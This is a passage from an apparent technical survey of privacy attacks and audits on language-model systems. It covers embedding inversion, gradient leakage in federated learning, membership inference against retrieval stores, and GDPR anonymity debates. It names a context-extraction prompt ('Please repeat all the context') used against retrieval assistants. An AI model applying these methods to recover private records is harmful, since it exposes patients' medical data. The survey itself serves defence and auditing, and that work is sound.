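Newer embedding models are vulnerable too. Elaasar and Lopes (*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, 2026) trained the same attack on current commercial models and tested it on 800 health-related prompts of 60 to 80 characters. The attack recovered 47.4% of them exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from Mistral's model. The prompts were short and often formulaic, so the rate for clinical notes may be quite different.

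Vec2Text needs days of training for each embedding model. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, avoid this by having an ordinary language model propose words and keeping the ones that bring the embedding closer to the target. This takes about 30 seconds per email. GPT-4 judged that over 80% of their reconstructions of Enron emails leaked information. That measure is generous, because GPT-4 was asked whether a reconstruction leaked "any information", and a garbled sentence with the right topic would count. For the Fabry patient, though, the topic alone is private information.

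An attacker needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, so a hospital might try to keep its choice of model secret. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) reports that an outsider can identify the model by sending odd queries, such as strings of random letters, and comparing the documents returned with those each candidate model would return. The outsider must know which documents are in the store, so a private archive is better protected than a public one. An attacker with leaked pairs doesn't need access to the model. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), an attack that never queried the embedding model learned from 4,000 leaked documents and reconstructed first sentences of clinical notes almost completely.

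### Noise on embeddings

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to each entry of the embedding. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced search quality by only 2%, while their reconstruction score fell to 13% of its original value.

That defence has since weakened. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why Vec2Text copes badly with noise. If the system adds fresh noise to everything it embeds, the attacker compares a noisy target with a noisy guess, and the two errors add up. Real texts occupy only a small part of the space of possible embeddings, so Wang and colleagues trained a network, using no clean embeddings, to move noisy embeddings back towards that part before inverting them. On texts cut to 32 tokens, this raised the reconstruction score (BLEU, which measures shared runs of words from 0 to 1) from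 0.19 to 0.49. Without noise, the score was 0.63.

This noise is far too small to give a meaningful differential privacy guarantee. If the hospital scales each embedding to length 1, two embeddings can be up to 2 apart. Under Gaussian differential privacy, a noise standard deviation of 0.01 then gives μ = 2 / 0.01 = 200, which is effectively no protection. Two notes whose embeddings are only 0.1 apart still have μ = 10. Reaching μ = 1 for any two notes would require a standard deviation of 2. With 768 numbers per embedding, the noise would be about 55 times as long as the embedding, and search would no longer work.

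*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) lists another defence, which multiplies all embeddings by a secret factor. If the factor is a single number and the original embeddings all had length 1, an attacker can undo the multiplication by rescaling each one to length 1.

### Recovering text from gradients

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their notes. A central server sends out the current model. Each hospital computes a gradient on its own notes and returns only the gradient, which looks nothing like a note to a human reader. The server averages the gradients, updates the model and sends it out again.

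*DAGER* (2024) showed that a server can often read the notes from it exactly. Inside the model, each token is a vector of d numbers. The gradient of a layer that multiplies these vectors by a table of parameters is

gradient = (token vectors)ᵀ × (error signals),

so each of its columns is a weighted sum of the vectors of the tokens that the hospital used. Suppose d is 3 and the hospital trained on two tokens. All the columns then lie in the plane through those two vectors, and the vector of any other word almost certainly lies outside it. The server can test every word in the vocabulary against the plane. To find the order, it uses the next layer, where the vector at each position depends on all the tokens up to that point. The server extends each sentence one token at a time and keeps the extensions that pass the same test.

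The attack stops working when the number of tokens reaches d, because the plane then fills the space and every word passes. For GPT-2, with d = 768, word overlap between recovered and original film reviews was 98% for batches of 32 and 3% for batches of 64. For Llama-2, with d = 4,096, it stayed above 97% for batches of 128. A gradient from the 1,500-token Fabry note would be well within Llama-2's limit. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the overlap only to about 95%.

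*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how one participating hospital can recover other hospitals' training sentences from averaged gradients, without controlling the server. Averaging over several hospitals had seemed safe because the combined gradient covers many more tokens. The attacking hospital works out the average gradient from two successive versions of the model and subtracts its own contribution. It then guesses sentences, checks whether each one's gradient is present in the remainder, and subtracts the gradients of confirmed sentences so that it can find sentences with fainter gradients.

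In one test, the remainder mixed 128 film-review snippets from four participants, with 2,048 tokens in all and d = 768. The first pass recovered 51 snippets exactly, and repeated subtraction raised this to 100, with no false recoveries. In another test, the attack recovered every email of up to 48 tokens but far fewer at 96 tokens, where a third of the emails it reported were wrong. The attack works fully only on models of one design, such as Pythia and GPT-J.

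### What aggregation and noise change

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the gradients. For example, suppose hospitals A, B and C have the values 4, 7 and 1 for one gradient entry. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 50 for A and B, 30 for A and C, and 20 for B and C, the server receives 84, −23 and −49. Individually, these don't reveal the hospitals' values, but they add up to 12, the correct total.

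With secure aggregation, the server can no longer run DAGER on one hospital's gradient. But the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues would still work, because it starts from the average, which every participant can calculate. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that a passive observer can often still link confidential information to one participant. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021), a dishonest server sends different models to different participants, so that everyone except the target returns a gradient of zero. The sum is then the target's gradient, even if the cryptography is perfect.

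Adding any noise to the gradients stopped DAGER, but *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) showed that this was a weakness of the attack. DAGER accepts or rejects each word with a strict test, and tiny errors make it fail. TIGER instead adjusts a guess gradually until it lies as close as possible to the right plane in 15 layers at once. The table gives the word overlap between recovered and original 16-token texts for a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

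| Texts per gradient | Attack | No noise | Noise of 0.00001 | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAGER | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | TIGER | 99% | 97% | 94% | 71% |
| 8 | DAGER | 86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | TIGER | 92% | 84% | 28% | 19% |

An overlap of 19% may be little more than common words such as "the". Kalikman and colleagues also found that the model's accuracy barely fell until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level at which they attacked it. Hospitals could therefore add more noise than the attack was tested against, with little loss of accuracy. Shrikanth and colleagues report that every noise level they tried reduced their own recovery to zero, while clipping the gradients did not reduce it. Given what happened to DAGER, the zero recovery under noise is weak evidence that a better attack would fail too.

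None of these noise levels comes with an ε, because a guarantee requires clipping as well as noise. Google uses both for its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than twenty models trained this way, two of them also with secure aggregation. It states the guarantees in another unit, ρ, which ranges from 0.2 to 2. The standard conversion gives an ε between about 3 and 12 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

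Federated learning also does not stop the finished model from memorising training data. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) extracted participants' training text from the final shared model with simple prompts, and larger models leaked more.

### Testing a document store

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model answer from documents it wasn't trained on. Suppose the hospital runs an assistant for staff and patients. When someone asks a question, the software embeds it, finds the few closest chunks in the store of notes, and pastes them into the model's prompt along with the question. The Fabry note doesn't change the model's parameters, but its text is in the prompt whenever a question retrieves it, so a test for the note doesn't depend on memorisation.

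In *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024) tested whether a document was in a retrieval database by quoting it in a prompt and asking the model whether it appeared in the context, yes or no. Quoting the document makes the search fetch it if it is there. They stored 8,000 of 10,000 medical questions or Enron emails, left out the other 2,000, and found that the answers efficiently revealed which were stored. Instructing the model not to answer such prompts was a highly effective defence for some models and datasets.

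Such prompts are also easy to spot. In Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a GPT-4o classifier recognised all of them but flagged only 1.2% of the questions used in the paper's own attack. In that attack, a language model reads the target document and writes 30 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without it. The attacker puts them to the system and concludes that the document is stored if the number of correct answers passes a cutoff, which is set using documents known to be absent. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack identified about twice as many stored documents as earlier ones did, for less than two cents per document, and in one set-up with health and nutrition texts it was nearly perfect.

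Thirty questions can be enough to tell whether the assistant has the Fabry note. Suppose it answers 90% of them correctly when it has the note and 50%, by guessing, when it doesn't. If the insurer flags the note at 22 or more correct answers, the false-positive rate is 0.8% and the true-positive rate is 99.8%. Five yes-or-no questions could not achieve a false-positive rate this low, because guessing gets all five right 3% of the time. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) uses only five questions, so it needs more information from each answer than whether it is right or wrong. It relies on entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another.

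General questions about Fabry disease would be useless to the insurer because the model can answer them from its training. Naseh and colleagues found this to be a common reason for failure. Questions about when the woman stopped teaching would work better. Even then, a positive result shows only that the store contains those facts. If a doctor pasted her history into a later note, the insurer can't tell from the test which note the answers came from.

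*E-MIA* (2026) points out that blocking word-for-word copying doesn't stop an attacker from finding out whether a record was used, because exam-style questions need no copied text. Blocking copying does make the notes harder to steal. An attacker who doesn't have the note can ask about infusions and add "Please repeat all the context". Naseh and colleagues' classifier caught 93% of such prompts, but a commercial filter caught 13%.

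### Examples in the prompt

Developers also put private text in a prompt as worked examples. The hospital might show a model five old notes with their correct billing codes, then ask it to code a new one. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters either.

Someone with a copy of the Fabry note can submit it and check the probability the model gives its code. If the note is among the five examples in the prompt, the model can copy the code from there. If the code gets a probability of, say, 0.95 with the note in the prompt and 0.30 without it, a cutoff between the two separates the cases. To set that cutoff, the tester has to know roughly how well the model would do without the note. Naseh and colleagues cite Duan and colleagues for a membership test of this kind, which needs a system that reveals probabilities. A note can influence the answer far more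 as one of five examples in a prompt than as one of 100,000 training notes. The same prompt may also serve thousands of users.

### Private answers by voting

Developers can make both systems differentially private with a vote. For the billing codes, the hospital splits 200 example notes into 40 groups of five and prompts the model with each group separately, counting each answer as a vote for a code. The hospital then picks a code at random, with a probability proportional to e^(ε × votes / 2). If 30 groups choose code A and 10 choose code B, the odds of picking A over B at ε = 1 are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Replacing the Fabry note can change only its own group's vote, which changes these odds by at most a factor of e.

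The same scheme works for a document store if the hospital splits it into 40 parts and searches each separately. For "Which antibiotic do we usually give for this infection?", most parts contain relevant notes and the vote is clear. For "When is this woman's next infusion?", only one part contains her note. The other 39 vote "don't know", so the odds in favour of "don't know" are e¹⁹ to 1.

That outcome follows from the guarantee. An answer that depends on one note reveals that the note is in the store, so a system that hides the note's presence has to withhold the answer. Her doctor needs an ordinary lookup, protected by controlling who may ask. The privacy loss from voting also adds up across answers. A hundred answers at ε = 1 each give a total ε of up to 100, and a model that writes whole sentences has to hold a vote for each token.

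### Hiding the computation and hiding the record

Hospitals often run such systems on another company's computers. Three technologies keep that company from reading the notes:

- Homomorphic encryption lets the company calculate on encrypted data. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can open it.
- Multi-party computation splits the data into random-looking shares held by several companies, none of which can read anything alone. Secure aggregation is a simple version for sums.
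- Secure hardware decrypts the notes only inside a sealed part of a chip, which the computer's operator can't look into.

Suppose the hospital puts its document store under homomorphic encryption, and the insurer gets access to the assistant through a patient account. The operator sees only encrypted data, but the system decrypts the answers for the user. When the insurer asks the same 30 questions, about 27 of the answers are right. Encryption is supposed to give the same answers as an unprotected system, so every test based on the answers has the same true-positive and false-positive rates as before.

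Conversely, a hospital that answers by private voting on an ordinary server limits what the insurer can learn, but anyone who runs the server can still read the notes. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated system, makes the same distinction between secure aggregation and differential privacy.

| Protection for the store | Can the company running the computers read the Fabry note? | Can a user's questions reveal that it is in the store? |
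|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Company holds only embeddings | Partly, by inversion | Yes |
| Encrypted computation or secure hardware | No, if the keys and chips are sound | Yes |
| Private voting | Yes | Only within the limit set by ε |
| Private voting on encrypted data | No, if the keys are sound | Only within the limit set by ε |

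## Proving that a record was used

Some people need a trace as evidence. A patient who refused permission for research may suspect that the hospital used his notes anyway. An author may need to show that a company used their books without paying, and a regulator may need to check a hospital's account of its data.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, designed an audit that tests whether a model was trained on a particular person's text. It needs only the model's ranking of possible next words, not their probabilities. The auditor trains ten reference models on other people's text, then has each one predict sentences word by word, some by people whose text it trained on and some by people whose text it didn't. For each person, the auditor counts how often the word they wrote came near the top of the ranking, further down or near the bottom. A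 classifier learns from these counts to recognise people whose text was used in training, and the auditor applies it to the disputed model. Rare words provide most of the information that distinguishes these people from others.

On small models trained on 300 people's Reddit comments, film dialogue or translated talks, the audit made no mistakes with unlimited queries. When it could query with only one sentence, chosen for its rare words, the AUC was between 0.8 and 0.9. The audit became less reliable as the number of contributors grew. With 4,000 Reddit users the AUC was still about 0.9, but more than a fifth of the people it flagged had contributed nothing, even though half of those tested were real contributors. The results were worse with 10,000 users.

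### Why a membership test falls short of proof

Better attacks might lower these error rates, but Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no membership test on ordinary text can settle such a dispute. Their argument has five steps:

1. The claimant has to show that the test has a low false-positive rate.
2. The rate that matters is the one for this record. It is the chance that the test would flag the patient's note if the hospital had trained its model in the same way but without the note.
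3. Measuring that chance takes models trained without the note.
4. The claimant can't produce them, because he doesn't know the rest of the training data or the recipe, and couldn't afford to train a large model anyway.
5. Nothing the claimant can measure instead gives the same rate.

Steps 3 and 4 are hard to dispute for a large commercial model. They are weaker for a hospital that fine-tuned a small public model, because a court could order the hospital to give an expert its patient notes and training procedure. The expert could then train models with and without the patient's note. Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests when the tester can rerun the training, as in research and privacy audits.

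Most of the disagreement is about step 5. The usual substitute is to run the test on text that the model can't have seen, such as notes written after training ended. This measures how often the test flags unseen records for one model, but the false-positive rate for the patient's note is how often the test would flag that note across models trained without it. Suppose that such models give the note a low loss half the time, by luck, but always give other unseen notes a high loss. A test that flags low loss would then make no errors on the other notes, but its false-positive rate for the patient's note would be 50%. Later text also differs from the training text in topic and wording, as in the WikiMIA benchmark.

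*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how a defendant could challenge such a test in court. The auditor shows the judge the flagged records and the test's low false-positive rate on a large dataset. The defendant then finds or generates records that closely resemble the flagged ones but that everyone agrees were never in the training data. In the paper's image experiments, the false-positive rate on such lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. Rezaei and Liu compare this with tests of firearm examiners, whose false-positive rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5% when the right gun could be missing from the samples. They conclude that current tests can show that a model memorised a type of record, but not which record it trained on. An investigator could still use a flag as a reason to look for other evidence.

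Another substitute is to compare texts published just before the model's cutoff date with texts published just after it. This removes most of the difference in topic, but it tests only a narrow window, which may not include the texts the developer used. If a developer collected a newspaper's archive in 2022 for a model with a 2023 cutoff, the data would include thousands of older articles but none from just before the cutoff.

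Authors could also compare a published text with their own unpublished drafts. But a final version tends to be better written than its drafts, which makes it more predictable even to a model that wasn't trained on it. Zhang and colleagues consider the more serious problem that publishing a text affects what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that the book could equally well have been about Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt of the book from its training data, but keeps Wikipedia pages, reviews and fan sites. The model will still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in the book's sentences. Comparing the two versions would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had used the book.

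### Planting the evidence in advance

A claimant who plans ahead can avoid all of these problems. Suppose a hospital sends notes to a software vendor under a contract that forbids training on them, and prints a random nine-digit number at the foot of each one. If the hospital later suspects that the vendor trained on the notes, it can measure the loss of the vendor's model on a note with its true number, and again with each of 999 other random numbers in its place. If the vendor never trained on the note, the true number is no more likely than the others to give the lowest loss, so the chance that it does is 1 in 1,000.

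If the claimant draws a string at random from N possibilities and accuses the developer only when the string ranks among the top k, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. For any model, at most k of the N strings can rank in the top k, so a random string is one of them with probability at most k/N. Because this holds for every model, nobody needs to train another one to estimate the false-positive rate.

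For the proof to hold, the claimant must really have drawn the string at random, and the string must not have influenced anything else the developer collected. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in the code of a web page, where only the programs that collect web pages will read it. However, developers can make those programs discard the string, and the method doesn't work on models trained before anyone planted one.

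Watermarking spreads the random signal through the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary at each position into "green" and "red" tokens, and a language model rewords the text so that green tokens appear more often than they would by chance. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how to test whether a model was trained on such text. The owner feeds the watermarked text to the suspect model and checks whether its top guess for each next token is green. If the key makes half of the vocabulary green, about half of the guesses should be green for a model that was not trained on the text. If 560 of 1,000 distinct guesses are green, the p-value, which is the probability of getting at least that many by chance, is about 1 in 12,000. Only distinct guesses count, because a model may repeat a green phrase from the prompt.

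Zhang and colleagues report that such tests can succeed when as little as 5% of the training text has a watermark. According to *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), the signal also depends on watermark strength, model size and fine-tuning method. Some designs bring back the original difficulty because they need models that an outsider may be unable to get. For example, *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) calibrates its tests on models that never trained on the watermarked text.

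In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the owner makes several reworded versions of each document, each with its own key, publishes one and keeps the others private. A paired statistical test then checks whether the suspect model predicts the published versions better than the private ones. This is similar to the draft comparison, but here a random key distinguishes the versions, so the published one is no more polished than the rest. The test flagged a one-billion-parameter Pythia model that had trained on the published versions and did not flag models that had never seen them. A hospital might object to software rewording its medical records, though it could keep the originals and send only reworded copies to the vendor.

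Extraction needs no preparation. If a model outputs a long passage from a text, it is unlikely to have done so by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If each of 50 tokens had only two plausible choices, there would be about 10¹⁵ continuations, and a million prompts would give a rate of about one in a billion. The estimate fails for predictable text, such as a stock paragraph in the patient's note, because a model may complete it without having seen it. Most training text never comes out word for word, so few claimants can use this method.

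### Collections instead of single records

Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained a model on a whole collection of texts. The claimant scores every text in the collection with several membership tests, does the same for similar texts that the model has never seen, and checks whether the two sets of scores differ. Combining scores from a thousand texts can reveal a signal that is too weak to detect in one.

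The method needs matching text that the model has not seen, and owners rarely have any. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) fine-tuned a model on one author's blog posts and found that even posts held back at random from the same author differed from the ones used. It also warns that a dishonest owner could choose unusual held-back texts to accuse an innocent developer. It proposes that a neutral arbiter generate artificial matching texts and correct for the differences that remain. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) uses only the model's output tokens, so its method can work with services that hide probabilities.

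The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how often a work appears in the training data. In a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) found that works become testable when they appear four to eight times, and that later training stages, which turn a raw model into an assistant, left 89% of the effect in place. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) objects to treating membership as a yes-or-no property, since some web texts occur once and others many times. An author whose book others have copied widely therefore has the best chance of a positive result, but also the most trouble showing whose copy the developer used.

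### Identifiers already in the text

Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, get matching unseen text for free from the same kind of random strings that can serve as ready-made canaries in an audit. One example is a hash, a fixed-length string that a program computes from a file and that looks random. Others are cryptocurrency addresses and shortened links, although their counts of identifiers in training data don't include links. Their test works as follows:

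1. The claimant searches the collection for identifiers and discards strings that aren't really random, such as those containing "0123456789".
2. For each identifier, the claimant generates 127 new ones in the same format and puts each into the same surrounding text in place of the original.
3. Several membership tests score all 128 versions. A classifier combines the scores, after learning how from other identifiers in the collection.
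4. The claimant ranks the real identifier among its 127 substitutes. If the developer never used the collection, every rank is equally likely. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far numbers stray from an even spread, gives the p-value.

Rossi and colleagues tried this on three Pythia models and on OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. They used 100 identifiers per collection and counted a p-value below 0.01 as proof of use.

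| Model | Collections in its training data | Highest p-value among them | p-values for collections it never saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 8 | 0.0001 | 0.96 and 0.07 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.61 and 0.08 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 8 | 0.0031 | 0.82 and 0.28 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 7 | 0.0003 | 0.90 |

The test detected all 31 collections that the models had trained on and produced no false positives. But only seven comparisons could have produced one, and a test with a 30% false-positive rate would still get all seven right about one time in twelve. The main reason to trust the false-positive rate is therefore that the identifiers were generated at random.

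On Stack Exchange text, none of the individual membership scores for the largest Pythia model had an AUC above 0.51, yet the combined test reached p = 0.0001. A single score with an AUC of 0.51, tested on 100 identifiers, would move the average rank by only about a third of its usual random variation. The classifier must therefore get its signal from a combination of scores, and it would be worth identifying that combination before anyone relies on the test in court.

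The substitutes also have to be generated in exactly the same way as the originals. In a separate experiment, Rossi and colleagues fine-tuned a small Pythia model and swapped uppercase and lowercase letters in the generated strings. The test then gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁴ for identifiers the model had never seen, so a claimant who made this mistake would have accused an innocent developer with apparent certainty. The researchers also extended the test to school mathematics problems by changing the numbers, and detected training on 100 problems. That version is less secure because whoever wrote a problem about 48 clips didn't pick the number at random and may have preferred one that divides neatly.

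Every copy of a file has the same hash, so a model may have learned a hash from somebody else's web page. A careful claimant would use only identifiers that occur nowhere else.

Private text may contain few identifiers. Rossi and colleagues found 13,182 in the GitHub part of Pythia's training data but only 4 in the Enron emails. Discharge notes probably contain about as few as the emails, unless the hospital's software adds a random document number to each note. In that case, the hospital could use those numbers to test whether a vendor's model used its notes, even if it hadn't planned for such a test.

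When the identifiers serve as canaries in a privacy audit, the auditor guesses which of c candidates is the real one. If the training had ε-differential privacy, defined by replacing one record with another, the guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε). At ε = 5, this limit is 99% with two candidates and 83% with 32. Random guessing is right 50% and 3% of the time, so each correct guess among 32 is much stronger evidence.

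Rossi and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Pythia on 197 passages with identifiers and a claimed ε of 5. The audit's lower bound on ε was 0.09 with two candidates, 0.72 with eight and 1.76 with 32. Even without any protection, the bound with 32 candidates was only 3.8, below the claimed 5, so the audit would miss many programs whose protection is broken.

### Evidence from inside the hospital

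Attribution methods start from the model's output. Influence functions, for example, estimate how the model's loss on that output would have changed if a given record had counted for less in training. The simplest version is the product of two gradients, one for the output and one for the record. The product is positive if training on the record pushed the parameters towards producing that output.

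*Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (Liu and Yang, 2024) was the first paper to apply influence functions to leaked personal details. Existing versions kept tracing leaks to the same few records, those containing tokens with very large gradients. Retraining models without those tokens showed that their true influence was sometimes zero. The paper's method, HAIF, gives these tokens less weight. Compared with the best earlier versions, it improved tracing accuracy by 21% to 74% when the output repeated the training text, and by 3% to 46% when the model had to infer the detail.

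These methods usually need an extra pass over all the training data. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) avoids this by saving compressed gradients during training, each linked to its source file. This added 2.6% to the time for fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model, compared with 10.7% for the best existing tool. Checking the quality of the answers is harder, because it takes hundreds of retraining runs. On a tiny model, Nautival's scores predicted the effect of removing records fairly well (a correlation of 0.64). On a model with 160 million parameters, no method's results were distinguishable from noise. When Nautival planted harmful examples in the training data, attribution was no better at finding them than looking for large gradients.

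Even a perfect attribution method wouldn't settle the patient's complaint. It needs the training data, so only the hospital or someone with access to its systems can run it. It also can't show whether his record was used, because it only ranks records that the hospital has already admitted using. One of those records always ranks first, even if the model learned the fact from a public website before the hospital fine-tuned it.

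A log of data use can show directly whether a record was used. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, built FG-Trac, which records when a training program loads each record, whether the record serves for training or testing, and how it influences other predictions at selected points. To make later edits detectable, the system computes a hash of every entry, hashes these together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the Merkle root. It publishes the root on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. Changing any entry would change the root. A patient who wants to check one entry in a log of a million needs only about 20 other hashes to recompute the root and compare it with the published one.

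Chen and colleagues tested the system on pictures and brain scans, not on text. Logging hardly changed accuracy. It added less than 2% to the training time of an image classifier, but made training on brain scans two and a half to three times slower. The log for 871 people's scans took up about 1.1 gigabytes. The entries come from the training program, not the model's behaviour, so a log works equally well for a model that has memorised nothing.

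A log entry is good evidence that the hospital used a note, but a missing entry is weak evidence that it didn't, because the Merkle root prevents later changes to the log but not omissions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't cover an operator who bypasses the logging, which is what the patient suspects.

### What protection does to proof

Differential privacy limits every test on the model, including those that use planted numbers, watermarks or extraction. At ε = 2, a test that wrongly accuses one hospital in a thousand can detect at most 0.74% of the notes a hospital did use. The patient who never gave permission would therefore fail to prove his case more than 99 times out of 100. The guarantee that keeps the insurer from learning about the Fabry patient also protects the hospital from his claim, because any test that worked for him would also work for the insurer.

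Song and Shmatikov trained a word-prediction model on comments from 5,000 Reddit users, with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 4.1 for each user's whole set of comments. Their audit did no better than guessing at whose comments had been used, although the guarantee would have allowed an AUC of up to 0.98. The audit must have failed partly because the model had learned so little, since it almost always predicted common words.

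The limit applies to one record, but evidence from many records adds up. Suppose a note's score varies with a standard deviation of 1, and training on the note raises it by a small amount s. Over k notes with separate traces, the total score rises by k × s and its standard deviation is √k, so the signal is s × √k standard deviations. Catching 80% of guilty vendors while wrongly accusing one in a thousand innocent ones takes a signal of about 3.9 standard deviations. The table shows how many notes this requires.

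| Rise in score per note (s) | AUC for a single note | Notes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the most that ε = 2 allows) | 0.64 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | about 1,500 |
| 0.02 | 0.506 | about 39,000 |

A hospital with 100,000 notes could therefore prove that a vendor had trained on them even if the vendor's model revealed almost nothing about any single note. The hospital would need to know how the scores would behave without training, which it could work out if it had put random numbers in the notes. Putting the same random phrase in every note could help even more, because all the notes would push the model in the same direction. In the best case, eight notes would be enough at ε = 2. In practice, private training may hide a repeated phrase better than this best case implies, as it did with the repeated email addresses and phone numbers that Noor and colleagues inserted.

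The audit by Rossi and colleagues gives some direct evidence that collections stay detectable. To get a lower bound of 1.76 at a claimed ε of 5, the auditor must have ranked the real identifier first for at least about 40 of the 197 passages, compared with about six expected by chance. But those passages were the model's whole fine-tuning set, and training went through them 20 times. A hospital's notes would be much harder to detect if they were a small part of a vendor's data.

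A patient with five notes lacks this advantage. Even with the largest rise that ε = 2 allows, his chance of proving use is about 2% if the notes leave separate traces, and at most 28% if they all push the model the same way. If the vendor makes the patient the unit of privacy, as it should for medical records, his chance falls back to less than 1%. The hospital can still prove its claim against the vendor after that change, provided it has enough patients. Under record-level protection, then, organisations can prove that someone used their data, but the individuals described in the data mostly can't.

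A log would let patients prove that their records were used without weakening the model's privacy guarantee, but it would also show anyone else who could read it exactly whose records were used. FG-Trac keeps the entries off the public ledger, releases them only to authorised people, and labels them with a hash of each person's identifier. If that identifier were an eight-digit patient number, someone who obtained the log could hash all 100 million possible numbers in minutes and find out whose records the hospital had used. Adding a secret key to the hash would prevent this. The influence scores are riskier. In Chen and colleagues' demonstration, one participant's report listed the pseudonyms of the people whose predictions that participant's scan had helped most, and they had the same diagnosis. A patient who asked about his own record would therefore learn something about other patients.

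## When a model counts as anonymous, and what deletion changes

A patient with five notes can rarely prove from outside that a hospital trained a model on them, but European law doesn't always require him to. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It lets people ask an organisation what it holds about them and, in many cases, have it deleted. These rights extend to a hospital's model if it contains personal data, but the GDPR doesn't apply if the model is anonymous.

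### What European regulators ask of a model

In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which Europe's national privacy regulators agree common positions, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The Board said no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that somebody extracts their data directly from the model and the likelihood that somebody obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both "insignificant". The Board sets no numerical threshold for this.

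Some models can't count as anonymous, such as one that a developer fine-tunes to imitate a particular person's voice. For others, regulators decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. They take into account cost, time, available technology and any extra information an attacker could get. The hospital's model might therefore count as anonymous while only staff can query it, but not after the hospital publishes the parameters.

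The developer has to supply the evidence that a model is anonymous. The EDPB wants the developer's records to cover the choice of training data, the steps taken to remove personal details, and training methods that make people harder to identify, such as differential privacy. The records should also include who tested the model, when and how, and the results. If a regulator can't confirm from these records that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to show compliance, even if nobody has extracted a name from the model.

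The French regulator, CNIL, similarly says in its guidance sheet *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* that a developer who considers a model anonymous should in most cases document the results of re-identification attacks on it. CNIL is also working with France's cybersecurity agency and others on a shared software library for such tests, in a project called *PANAME*.

### The argument that models store nothing

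A few months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority had reached the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). Its argument has four steps:

1. A language model splits text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments tells anyone anything about a person.
2. Training keeps only the mathematical relationships between fragments, drawn from all the training text together.
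3. The EU's Court of Justice has treated things like internet addresses and vehicle numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property. The relationships between tokens do not.
4. Attacks that extract training text don't change this. The law ignores means of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and these attacks need expertise and a copy of the training data to check whether the output is real.

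So nobody can demand deletion from the model itself, and an organisation may lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. People keep their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and training must still comply with the law.

The first three steps apply equally to an ordinary text file, which also stores "Mia Müller" as a series of numbers, none of which means anything alone. Yet the file contains her name. What matters is whether someone can get the information back. The EDPB accordingly holds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

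The strength of the fourth step depends on the model. The step is plausible for an average web page that appeared once in a large model's training data, since Hayes and colleagues needed 128 reference models to detect such text at all. It is much weaker for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on a small archive. Li and colleagues recovered thousands of identifiers by prompting with the first lines of training records. A neighbour who already knows some facts about the Fabry patient can also check a draft note about the patient without the training data. Even the Hamburg DPA advises organisations to guard their models against extraction.

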